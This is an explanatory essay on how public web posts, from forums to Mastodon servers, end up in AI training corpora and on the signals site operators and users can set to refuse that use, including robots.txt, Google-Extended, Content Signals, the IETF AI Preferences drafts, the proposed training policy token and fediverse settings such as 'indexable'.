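# Respecting community consent norms in AI training data beyond robots.txt

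## How web pages become training data and what robots.txt can say

AI developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from public websites. Programs called crawlers automatically visit the pages and copy them. The site operator (whoever controls a website's files and settings) can ask crawlers to avoid some or all of the site through robots.txt, a text file at the site's root.

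Robots.txt works best for an operator who knows which crawlers exist and wants to keep particular ones out. It is less useful to others, such as forum members, who usually can't edit it but often share expectations about who may repeat their posts and for what purpose. Such shared expectations, written down or not, are community norms. People disagree about what a developer owes to a norm that isn't expressed in a file, and part of that disagreement depends on how a page gets from a website into a model and who has a chance to object.

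### From forum post to training corpus

Suppose a woman posts on a public forum for people with a chronic illness about how she came off a drug. The forum is open because newly diagnosed people find it through search engines. Its members understand that nobody should repeat such stories elsewhere without asking.

She can keep the text out of every model by not posting it, and the operator can put the thread behind a login, but either choice would hide the story from the people she wrote it for.

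Once the post is public, crawlers find it. One of them probably belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that keeps a free archive of the web and, according to Common Crawl (2025), fetches several billion new pages each month. Common Crawl's *CCBot*, a help page for site operators, gives the two lines of robots.txt that keep its crawler, CCBot, away. The woman can't add those lines herself and can only ask the site's operator to do so.

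The post is now in the archive, where anyone can download it. Some people can still refuse at this stage. Publishers have sent Common Crawl legal requests to leave their material out, and in September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing the list of requests because many users of the archive did not know they existed. The announcement refers to publishers and content owners, and the procedure does not easily fit a forum member who controls no website.

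Developers often keep their next steps secret. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain in *Apertus* that even companies that release their models for download often reveal little about the training data beyond its size. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process for one of its models. They began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots that ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut the pool to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality, and the team drew most heavily on those with high scores, repeating some up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the main training corpus, the text from which the model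 learns, and made up 76.1 percent of it.

A long first-hand account in plain English could well pass all these filters. The quality classifier's examples of good text included answers from a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations. Neither the woman nor the operator has any part in these steps. The filters test language, length, repetition and quality, so the only refusals that affect the pool are those CCBot encountered when it fetched the page.

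Developers can also apply a robots.txt refusal to pages collected before it was added. Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that builders of web corpora apply robots.txt only when crawling, if they apply it at all. For Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, they collected the robots.txt files in force in January 2025 from the largest domains, up to a million English and a million non-English ones. Where a file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the matching content from snapshots going back to 2013. If the forum's operator added a refusal in 2024, this procedure would also remove a 2019 copy of the post. *CuraWeb*, a corpus described in July 2026, still uses Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024.

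Once training starts, only the developer can still refuse, by stopping or by leaving the post out of the next model.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994. According to *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994), most robot authors on a mailing list agreed to it after robots had swamped servers with rapid requests and visited unsuitable pages. Nobody enforced it. In *ANNOUNCE*, Koster (1994) recommended it for large archives, temporary files, and cases where "you simply don't want to serve robots".

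The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022 under the number RFC 9309. In it Koster, Illyes and colleagues define a file made up of groups. A group opens with one or more user-agent lines, each of which holds a user-agent token, the name of the crawler that the group addresses. Below them stand lines that allow or disallow paths, a path being the part of a web address after the site's name. An asterisk in place of a name covers every crawler that has no group of its own. The forum's operator might write this:

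```text
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /threads/
Allow: /threads/welcome/
```

GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data, finds its name in the second group of the file, so it follows that group and ignores the first. CCBot finds no group with its name, so it follows the first. Each crawler then compares the address it wants with the paths in its group and applies the rule with the longest matching path.

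| Path | GPTBot | CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| /threads/4821 | must stay out | may fetch |
| /threads/welcome/rules | may fetch | may fetch |
| /members/ann | may fetch | must stay out |

The post about the drug is at the first path, which matches only the Disallow line for GPTBot. The second path matches two of GPTBot's lines, one of nine characters and one of seventeen. The longer line takes precedence, and it allows crawling. If the two were equivalent, the Allow line should take precedence.

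In the third result, GPTBot may fetch the member profiles even though the wildcard group disallows them, because GPTBot follows only its own group. That group has no line about /members/, and a path that no rule matches is open. To keep GPTBot out of the profiles, the operator has to repeat the first Disallow line in the second group. In the first row, CCBot may fetch the post that GPTBot may not, and any developer can then take the post from the archive.

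The standard also treats a missing robots.txt as permission to fetch everything. If a server or network error makes the file unreachable, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed, but after a long outage, for example 30 days, it may treat the file as missing. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". They advise operators who need real control to use a security measure such as a password, and they note that listing a path in the file makes its location public.

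### Training, search and grounding

Companies fetch the same page for different purposes, and they give their programs different names so that site operators can treat them differently. Crawling for training copies pages into a corpus. Crawling for search builds an index that a search service uses to find pages for its users. Grounding means retrieving web pages when a question is asked so that a model can base its answer on them. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to supply a model with current pages: developers keep large databases of web content that they continually refresh, or an AI agent sends out a program to open a page in the middle of a task. A program that opens a page because a person asked an AI assistant a question is called a user-triggered fetcher.

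The forum has reason to treat search, page fetching and training differently. Search brings it new members. If the woman later deletes her post, a fetcher that visits the page will no longer find it, but the copy in a training corpus remains.

OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages in response to a user's question. A site operator can allow the search crawler and block the training one. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that an earlier version had placed all three under robots.txt. Anthropic has a similar set, ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User, but tells operators that disabling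 Claude-User stops it from retrieving their pages for a user. An operator who wants to keep pages out of AI answers can therefore rely on robots.txt with Anthropic, but perhaps not with OpenAI.

Common Crawl offers no such choice, since one crawler serves everybody who uses the archive. *Balancing Discovery and Privacy* (Xue, 2024) points out that an operator who blocks CCBot to avoid training also drops out of any search index built on the archive. The boundaries between purposes can also change. Four large companies have backed a common training opt-out for robots.txt. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at Google, it will also cover grounding for Gemini models.

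### Preferences, consent and norms

An Allow or Disallow line in robots.txt states whether a crawler may fetch a page, but RFC 9309 provides no way to state how the page may be used afterwards. Companies have worked around this by tying crawler names to purposes. OpenAI, for example, treats a Disallow for GPTBot as a sign that the site's content should not be used for training. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), an IETF draft, proposes a new kind of line that would state which uses the operator accepts, while Allow and Disallow would continue to govern acquisition.

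A preference is what somebody would like to happen, while consent is permission given by someone entitled to give it, with some idea of what it is for. An operator can state a preference in robots.txt, but a developer cannot infer consent from a missing refusal, because an operator who welcomes AI training and one who has never thought about it may leave the same file. Many files never mention an AI crawler. In the sample used in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 64.1 percent of robots.txt files contained only rules for all crawlers at once. Even a blanket refusal is ambiguous. It asks every crawler without its own group of rules to stay out, but Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* that it does not count as an objection to training under the new common opt-out.

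A community norm differs from both. The operator's instruction has a definite text and comes from the party that controls the server. The norm on the illness forum consists of what members expect of each other and how they react when someone breaks it. It may be unclear in some cases, and some members may not share it. The instruction and the norm can also conflict. An operator might block crawlers to save bandwidth on a site whose members would be glad to help train a model, or might admit every crawler to gain traffic while the members object. A developer that obeys the file has followed the operator's instruction, but whether it has also respected the members depends on how well the operator represents them.

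### Where the file falls short

A site's operator often represents the people whose work appears there only loosely. The 1994 robots.txt text lists as a possible drawback that "only a server administrator can maintain such a list", and not the people who look after individual documents on the server. OpenAI made a similar point about AI in a position paper for a workshop on crawling opt-outs, calling robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears.

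The operator may not have written the file either. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million reachable sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains in October 2026, looking for opt-out signals, which are machine-readable statements that content should not be used for a given purpose. He then compared the robots.txt files with the templates of known platforms and hosting companies. Defaults set by these vendors accounted for 15 to 78 percent of the opt-outs from AI training, depending on the country. When a vendor turned the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95 percent of its sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners had to turn it on themselves. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent". It makes it hard to read either an opt-out or its absence as the considered choice of the person who runs the site, let alone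 of those who write on it. The figures do not show that owners disagree with the defaults, since someone who leaves a setting alone may be content with it.

A second gap is that robots.txt applies to only one host and doesn't cover copies elsewhere. Anthropic tells operators to place the file on every subdomain they want to close to its crawler. If another member quotes the drug story on a blog, the blog's file governs that copy. Such copying is routine on social networks that pass posts between servers. Removing duplicates from a corpus can make the problem worse. When the Olmo 3 team found near-identical documents, it kept the one with the latest crawl date. The surviving copy of a reposted story may therefore carry the address of the site that reposted it, and a filter that works by domain, like the one for Apertus, would then apply that site's robots.txt instead of the original site's.

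An operator who learns about AI training after a crawl can block further crawling, but robots.txt also has no line for requesting the removal of old copies. Under the draft by Illyes and Thomson, a changed preference applies only once a crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again. Anthropic likewise describes a block on ClaudeBot as a signal about a site's "future materials". The Apertus team removed such earlier copies on its own initiative.

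The last gap is that robots.txt cannot give crawlers reasons or conditions they will act on. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". The operator can only allow or disallow a named crawler on a given path. Operators can explain their reasons in a comment after a # sign, but crawlers ignore comments when applying the rules. The illness forum's norm is to ask first, which is a condition. Its members might agree to a hospital's research project and refuse a commercial chatbot, or agree to both if someone removed their user names. To express any of this under RFC 9309, the operator would have to reduce it to Allow or Disallow for each crawler, and know beforehand which crawler was coming and what its owner meant to do with the pages.

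## Opt-out signals written for AI

Since 2022, AI companies, an art website and a group of internet engineers have tried to fill some of these gaps with signals that specify a use, such as training, instead of a crawler or in addition to one. Some signals cover only training. Others also cover the answers an AI assistant writes from pages it has just retrieved, and engineers and publishers have found it much harder to agree on those signals.

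### From crawler names to Content Signals

Most of the rules that AI companies act on today are still specific to each company. A site operator writes one group of rules for GPTBot, another for Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and so on for each named training crawler. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that site owners must "constantly update an ever-growing list of crawlers".

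Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for both search and AI models, so site operators had no separate AI crawler to block. Blocking Googlebot to avoid training would also remove their sites from search results. In 2023 Google therefore introduced Google-Extended, a control token, which is a name in robots.txt that has no crawler of its own and governs how a company uses pages it has fetched. If a site disallows Google-Extended, Googlebot still visits and Google Search still lists its pages.

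According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), a single refusal through the Google-Extended token keeps pages out of both the training of Gemini models and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. It does not affect AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search, for which Google has a separate opt-out. An operator can apply the token to a whole site, some directories or single pages, as a submission to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes.

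NoArchive is a value in a page's robots meta tag, a line of HTML that crawlers read and visitors don't see. Site owners originally used it to ask search engines not to show a stored copy of the page. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining noarchive*, Google dropped it in 2024, but Bing now treats it as a request to keep the page out of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and out of AI training.

Because such a tag belongs to one page, a platform's software can write it on one member's pages and leave it off another's. DeviantArt, a site where artists post their work, used this in November 2022 when it introduced two new values:

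```text
<meta name="robots" content="noai, noimageai">
```

DeviantArt's "noai" tag is a request that developers not train on anything in the page, and its "noimageai" tag is the same request for the page's images only. DeviantArt at first let each artist choose whether to use the tags. After members protested, it put them on every artwork by default.

Few other sites followed. In October 2024, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago found noai on 17 of the 10,000 highest-ranked domains and noimageai on 16. The large AI companies had pointed operators to robots.txt, so operators had little reason to add a tag that those companies had not promised to read. The tag also fails when a program downloads an image from its own address, as builders of image datasets usually do, because the program never opens the page that contains the tag. To cover that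 case, the operator has to send the same words in an HTTP header, a line that the server sends with the file.

In 2023, Spawning, a start-up that makes opt-out tools for artists, proposed a file called ai.txt, meant to be checked when training data is downloaded. An image dataset is often just a list of web addresses, and whoever trains on it fetches the images later, sometimes years after the crawl that produced the list. The downloading program is supposed to read ai.txt at the site's root just before fetching anything and skip the file types the operator has disallowed. A refusal added today could then protect images on an old list, if the program checks for the file.

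Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, went back to robots.txt in September 2025. Its Content Signals add one line to a group:

```text
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Of the three signals, search covers an index that returns links and short excerpts, ai-train covers training and fine-tuning, and ai-input covers feeding a page to a model so that it can write an answer, which includes grounding. An operator can set each signal to yes or no. Leaving one out, as with ai-input here, neither grants nor refuses permission for that use. Any site can write the line, and Cloudflare adds it by default for some customers.

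| Signal | Where it goes | Who can set it | Use it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, ClaudeBot | robots.txt | Site operator | Training by one company |
| Google-Extended | robots.txt | Site operator | Gemini training, plus grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
| NoArchive, as Bing reads it | Page tag or HTTP header | Operator, or the author if the platform offers a setting | Copilot answers and training |
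| noai, noimageai | Page tag or HTTP header | Operator, or the author if the platform offers a setting | Training on the page, or on its images only |
| ai.txt | Separate file at the site's root | Site operator | Training, by type of file |
| Content Signals | robots.txt | Site operator, or Cloudflare for its customers | Search, AI input and training, each separately |

The woman on the illness forum could use only the page tags, and only if the forum's software gave her a setting for them.

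### The IETF's common vocabulary

A developer that wants to respect a refusal has to recognise several formats and decide whether "training" means the same thing in each. The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to agree on one set of terms. Cooper writes that it did so partly because a European code of practice for AI companies was being drafted, whose signatories promise to respect machine-readable preferences. The group divided the work into a vocabulary, which defines the uses of content, and an attachment draft, which specifies how a website states its preferences about those uses.

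Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit the vocabulary. The August 2026 version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has two categories. One is AI model training, which means using a file to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. This includes fine-tuning and training a small generative model, but not training a model that only sorts or predicts. If a hospital used the forum's posts to train a program that estimates the risk of relapse, a refusal of AI model training would not apply.

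The search category covers applications whose main purpose is to select pages and send users to them. The results must link to the original location, and any excerpts must help users judge whether a result is relevant. Summaries don't count as search. Under this category, a search company may train AI models on the pages, but it may use those models and their outputs only for search.

For each category, a developer ends up with one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. If a site has stated no preference, the value is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what the developer should then do. They also let the recipient decide whether to follow a preference. The December 2025 version, Keller and Thomson (2025), listed priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, including free expression, safety, research and accessibility, but that list had been removed by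 August 2026.

Keller and Thomson allow for several parties to state preferences about the same file, and the most restrictive one applies when these conflict. If the woman could attach a refusal to her post, it would override the operator's permission. Keller and Thomson also warn developers not to assume whose preference a signal expresses. A line in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, and whoever wrote it may have been passing on other people's preferences or combining several. An operator could therefore use the vocabulary to state a community's decision, but a developer could not distinguish it from the operator's own view.

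The format cannot yet express conditions. A later standard could add qualifications to a preference, and the format leaves space for extra parameters, but for now programs must ignore any parameter they do not recognise. The forum therefore still has to express its rule of asking first as a yes or a no.

The attachment draft by Illyes and Thomson supplies the means of stating all this. In the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), it adds a rule called Content-Usage to robots.txt, with an optional path and then the preference:

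```text
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /threads/welcome/ train-ai=y
```

Under these rules, every crawler may fetch the whole site, but the operator asks for no training on it except on the welcome threads. A server can also send the preference as an IETF Content-Usage header with a single response, so the operator can set a different preference for one post or image.

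Website operators have had little reason to write either. Lumar, a company that sells website auditing software, reported on its page *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026) in August 2026 that the attachment draft had expired at its October 2025 version and that nobody had deployed it.

The delay goes back to a failed attempt to finish the vocabulary. A design team met for two days in July 2025, and afterwards the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus with two issues left, according to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025). The group then put version 03 to a last call, when members raise final objections before a document moves on. The last call ended on 18 September 2025 without agreement. Five days later, the group's deadlines for both documents moved from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the change log in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The group was still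 working on both in November 2026.

In October 2025, members met in Zürich and reconsidered how to draw the categories. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes a move from categories based on input, or what a company feeds into a system, to categories based on output, or what reaches the user. In their August 2026 definitions of training and search, Keller and Thomson follow the output approach by trying to describe observable outcomes rather than a system's internal workings.

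The group remains most divided over grounding. Suppose an AI assistant retrieves the woman's post and paraphrases it in an answer about coming off the drug. This isn't training, because the model has not changed, and it isn't search, because a paraphrase is a summary. An operator who had refused training and allowed search under the August definitions would have expressed no preference about this use. Publishers care a great deal about it, because a reader who gets a full answer may never visit the page. To honor a refusal, a search company would have to treat the links and the written answer on the same results page differently.

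Cooper says the group has made progress on training and, after more heated discussion, has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. It is still arguing over a broader category, which members have called AI use, inference or grounding. Keller and Thomson published version 08 in September 2026. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site operators, lists training, AI answers and search as three uses that the group now tries to separate.

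### How the policy token works

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, took the one definition that was nearly settled and proposed a quicker way to use it. His ten-page draft, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, introduces a policy token, a name in robots.txt that stands for a use and addresses every participating company. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the same day that they would honor it. Rijo reproduces the draft's example:

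```text
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name in the first line does not belong to any crawler. A company that has fetched a page looks up its path in this group and applies the longest matching rule, as it would for a crawler. A page at /about matches only the Disallow line, so the operator is asking companies not to train on it. A photograph at /press-kit/team.jpg matches both lines, and the longer Allow line takes precedence, which here expresses a preference in favor of training.

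Kelley gives compatibility as the reason for this form. A Content-Usage line is new to robots.txt, and parsers skip lines they don't recognize. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that Google's parser does this. The policy token instead appears in an ordinary User-Agent line, followed by the usual Allow and Disallow rules, so a company can use its existing parser to check whether those rules allow access to a page, as if the token were the name of a crawler.

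Kelley's one departure from the usual matching is that the wildcard group never applies to the policy token, so a blanket refusal does not count as an objection to training. This may seem unhelpful to someone who believed the asterisk covered everything, but the opposite rule would have been worse. Many sites have a wildcard group that allows all crawlers, usually for search engines, and that rule would have counted all of these sites as in favor of AI training.

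An operator whose robots.txt file has no `__usage_ai-training` group has stated no preference. Sasson notes, based on the draft, that no robots.txt file had this group when Kelley submitted the draft. An operator who blocked GPTBot and ClaudeBot years ago has to add the group to reach the other participants.

The group also doesn't affect crawling. A training crawler that respects it may still request the page, but the company is supposed to leave the page out of its training data. An operator who objects to the copying or the server load still needs a Disallow line for each crawler or a block on the server.

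### What each company has promised

Kelley's draft defines what the operator asks for, and each company decides which of its products the request reaches.

Opting out through the token will have the widest effect at Google. If a site does so without mentioning Google-Extended, Google will act as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, according to a post by Google's John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Refusing training will therefore also remove the site from grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI. An operator who wants Gemini to cite the site will have to allow Google-Extended explicitly. Because Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, Sasson finds no way in Google's documentation to keep the citations and refuse the training. Google plans to start applying the token in early 2027.

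Microsoft treats training and grounding as separate preferences. It will read the token as a preference about training and add a grounding preference, which operators set page by page and which allows grounding by default. A middle setting lets Microsoft use a page in its own products, such as Copilot, but keeps the page out of the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Operators can also set the training preference for a single page through a tag or header, which overrides robots.txt. A forum could build on this to let members set the preference for their own posts, though only Microsoft has said it will read such a tag.

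Reports disagree on when Microsoft's old opt-out ends. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says that NoArchive and the related tag NoCache retire on 1 February 2027. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) sets out Microsoft's own timeline. Microsoft begins to honor the new preferences on 1 February, and sites with the old tags have until 1 March to switch if they want to keep their restrictions. The correct retirement date is therefore 1 March.

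Some sites could lose the old protection earlier. According to Sasson, once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores all the site's remaining NoArchive and NoCache tags. An operator who switches only a few pages to the new preferences in February would open the rest to grounding. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference, valid until 30 September 2027, in Microsoft's webmaster tools.

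OpenAI's promise is narrower. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, the company says it will honor the token for "foundational generative AI training" and hopes to implement it "in the coming months". Its existing crawler controls stay in force. OpenAI has not explained what it will do when the token and those controls conflict, for instance when a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token. Under the rule in the IETF vocabulary, the refusal would take precedence.

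The reports on Anthropic also conflict. Owen (2026), in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content*, relays a report in The Verge that Anthropic alone had already adopted the token, and Abu-Fadel writes that the company is rolling out support now. Kelley himself told the working group only that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft", in a message which Rijo quotes. He gave no completion date and added that support across the company's services would take time. This is the best evidence available, and it describes work in progress, so an operator who wants to keep ClaudeBot away should leave the existing rule in place.

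Meta has not joined. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences about their content, but he did not commit to this signal.

### Objections from publishers and researchers

Abu-Fadel, citing a Digiday article, reports two complaints from Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition that develops standards for publishers. The first is that the draft, as Springer reads it, treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Strictly speaking, that overstates the draft's position, since a site without the group has stated no preference. But none of the four companies has promised to leave such sites out of its training data, so for a publisher who has never heard of the token, the result is the same as permission.

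Springer also objects that the companies backed the draft together before the IETF had reviewed it, which he calls "the antithesis" of the standards process. Kelley's text is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which has no formal standing. Cooper notes that the IETF receives more than a thousand of these every year, while the working group adopted the vocabulary and the attachment draft by rough consensus. But she expects the token's status to matter little in practice. If the largest AI and search companies read the token and operators update their files to use it, it may become the standard way to refuse training whatever the IETF decides.

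The companies say the early start helps website owners, who would no longer need separate instructions for every developer. Google cites requests from publishers, civil society groups and regulators for an easier method. Mueller adds that the token makes the IETF's definition of training available while discussion of the remaining vocabulary continues, and that support from the major providers will help a lasting standard to emerge. This is a fair defence of acting early, since the working group has already missed its deadline by more than a year. It answers Springer's worry about who decides less well, because a working group will find it hard to change a format that four large companies have built and many websites have adopted. In *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, posted to the group's mailing list on 25 November, Nottingham (2026) raised the further difficulty of how the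 group should deal with competition law.

Cooper's main criticism is that the token covers training but has no counterpart for search. The two companies that hold almost the entire web search market were among its backers, and they could have made it simple for a site to say "search: yes; AI training: no". Mueller's explanation that the rest of the vocabulary is still under discussion is reasonable for grounding, where the members remain far apart, but weaker for search, whose definition they have mostly agreed on. That definition also excludes summaries, so a shared search signal would have let operators accept links and excerpts without accepting AI-written answers. Cooper observes that the industry's attention has meanwhile moved from training to the use of web pages when a model answers, which the token leaves to each company's own controls.

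Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, calls the token "window dressing", although he grants it is one more control worth having. He points out that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl's. The operator of the illness forum might add the group in 2027 and find that a developer had taken the woman's post from a copy made in 2024. A company could meet this objection by checking the source site's current preference before training on a page from any supplier, much as the Apertus team did with ordinary robots.txt rules.

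## How fediverse communities state their wishes

On the illness forum, only the operator can put a refusal into a file. Members of the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts, have more say. Mastodon, the best-known software for running such a server, lets each account state some preferences of its own. Members have argued about consent for years, first over research and search engines and later over AI training. But servers send copies of posts to other servers, often without the author's preferences.

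### How a post spreads

Anyone can start a Mastodon server, also called an instance, by installing the free software. The server's administrator decides who may join and sets the rules. *Labour pains*, an article on content moderation in Mastodon, describes this as social media run by smaller groups that choose how and when to interact. Their servers communicate through a common protocol, ActivityPub, which dates from 2018. Lemmy, a discussion site similar to Reddit, and the video service PeerTube also use it.

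Suppose the woman with the chronic illness posts her story on a small Mastodon server for patients. Her server sends the text to the other servers where she has followers. According to Mastodon's documentation, a Mastodon server that receives the text saves it as a post in its own database. If a follower boosts the post, sharing it with their own followers, more servers fetch a copy from hers. If she deletes it, her server sends a delete message, and other Mastodon servers remove their copies. Servers that run other software may not.

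The blog post *Protecting artists on the fediverse* considers whether an artists' network that opposes AI training could safely join. It points out that these copies exist as soon as a user publishes a post, and that the servers holding them may have different policies. The robots.txt file on the patients' server doesn't affect those copies.

### Forty servers and one crawler

A member asked in *Blocking AI crawlers on the fediverse* what it means to block OpenAI's crawler on one server when other servers hold the same posts. Suppose a post reaches 40 servers, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing a given training crawler, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 refuse is 0.8^40, or about 0.013 percent. On average, eight servers would let the crawler in, and any one of them would be enough for it to collect the post.

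This assumes that every server shows its copy to any visitor. A crawler has no account, so it can access only what a logged-out visitor can, which depends on the server's software. Mastodon normally sends logged-out visitors who open a remote post (one written on another server) to the original. However, remote replies can still appear under a local post, and remote posts can appear in public timelines that the administrator has left open. Other software shows the copies in full. For example, a post by Eugen Rochko, who created Mastodon, is readable with its replies and without a login on a server that isn't his.

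The exponent should therefore be the number of servers that show the post to visitors, which may be much smaller than the number that store it.

| Servers that show the post to visitors | Chance that all of them refuse |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.013% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 80% |

If nearly all her followers use Mastodon, one of the lower rows is probably more accurate. With followers on Lemmy-like sites, or a popular thread that many servers display, a higher row would fit better.

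The servers' refusals are also probably not independent. Servers with the same software start with the same robots.txt, and an administrator who never edits it keeps whatever refusals it contains. In the extreme case, all 40 servers share one default file, which has an 80 percent chance of refusing the crawler. The chance that they all refuse is then 80 percent, however many servers there are. The people who write Mastodon's default file can therefore do more for the woman than any single administrator.

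*Protecting artists on the fediverse* concludes that every fediverse site has a moral obligation to keep crawlers away from posts it has received from elsewhere. The calculation at least explains why the duty would have to apply to every site, since one site's refusal does little for a widely followed author while other servers remain open to crawlers. The calculation leaves out another route mentioned in the blog post, in which an AI company runs a fediverse server itself and receives posts through federation, without crawling.

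### What members can set for themselves

The simplest signal is a hashtag in the member's profile. Members use "#nobot" to ask automated accounts and tools to leave them alone, and "#noindex" to ask search tools to skip their posts. These tags are customs with no formal definition, so a member who writes "#nobot" may be thinking of spam accounts, search engines or AI training. Other servers receive the tag as part of the member's profile, but the posts themselves don't include it. A program that has only a post must look up the author's profile to find the tag, and will do so only if its developer thought to check for it.

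The noindex page tag tells search engines to leave a page out of their results. Mastodon adds it to a member's pages if the member opts out of search engines in the settings. A crawler has to fetch the page to find the tag, so the tag doesn't prevent copying. It also isn't carried over to the pages that other servers build for their copies of the member's posts. The blog thenexus.today warned that the opt-out doesn't work as people expect and gives those at risk of harassment a false sense of security.

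Two further settings belong to the account and are shared with its profile. The first, "discoverable", determines whether the member appears in Mastodon's profile directory. It appears under "Privacy & Reach", where, according to the help thread *Mastodon "discoverability"?*, its label refers to featuring the user's profile and posts in discovery algorithms. Mastodon's documentation says that outside search engines and indexing tools may also treat the setting as a sign of the user's preferences, and recommends that they respect it.

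The second, "indexable", comes from a Fediverse Enhancement Proposal, a document in which developers suggest a convention for others to adopt. Claire (2023), in *FEP-5feb*, defined it as a single value in the data that describes an account:

```text
"indexable": true
```

If the value is true, servers should make the author's public posts available for search. If it is false, servers must not let other users find them through search, except for posts those users have already interacted with, such as bookmarks. An author who switches from true to false can expect servers to remove older posts from search as well. Mastodon has supported the flag since version 4.2.0. Claire calls it "purely advisory", because nobody can technically stop a program from indexing public posts, and asks developers not to let users believe otherwise. The proposal covers only search and does not mention AI training.

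*FEP-5feb* recommends treating a missing value as a refusal, whereas a missing robots.txt counts as permission. In the proposal's discussion thread, Claire explained that Mastodon had deliberately limited search since 2017, so many users expected their posts not to be searchable by strangers. Any other default would have exposed old posts without their authors' consent. A participant from the Lemmy side objected that everyone there assumes all content is public and searchable. Claire replied that projects have different expectations, so the proposal recommends the default but does not require it. Another participant wanted a third state for people who had not chosen, arguing that a default reflects Mastodon's philosophy more than any user's intention.

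Participants also disagreed about whether to attach the flag to the account. Some wanted it on each post, so that a server handling the post would not have to look anything up. Claire answered that an author who changed her mind would then have to update every post, whereas an account flag needs one message. That is a good reason to use an account flag for search engines, which can drop a post later, but it matters less for a training corpus, whose developer may never check the account again.

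Fedibird, a modified version of Mastodon, lets users set a default for the account and then decide for a single post whether everyone, only followers or only the people mentioned may find it. *FEP-268d* proposes the same controls for other software. The signal covers only the copies that servers exchange, so the web page still needs robots.txt or a noindex tag. Mastodon also controls the page tag through a separate setting, so one participant in the FEP-5feb thread found that Google still indexed the pages even though "indexable" was set to false.

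Visibility is the only signal that members can give within a post itself. The author can address the post to the public, to followers or to the people mentioned. A fourth level, long called "unlisted", lets anyone with the address read the post but keeps it out of the public timelines. On 2 December 2026, version 5.0 relabelled this level "Hide from search results" because, according to Mastodon (2026), the previous name, "quiet public", was confusing. The new label is clearer about search, but it still gives authors no way to tell developers what they think about training. Bluesky, a separate network, has proposed an account setting that would explicitly cover generative AI.

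### What administrators can set

Authorized fetch, which Mastodon's documentation calls secure mode, requires other servers to sign every request for a post, even a public one. Suppose the patients' server has blocked another server, and a third server passes on a boost of the woman's post. The blocked server then requests the text from the patients' server. With authorized fetch, the patients' server can identify the blocked server by its signature and refuse the request. It has less effect on crawlers, because a program can open the post's ordinary web page without a signature.

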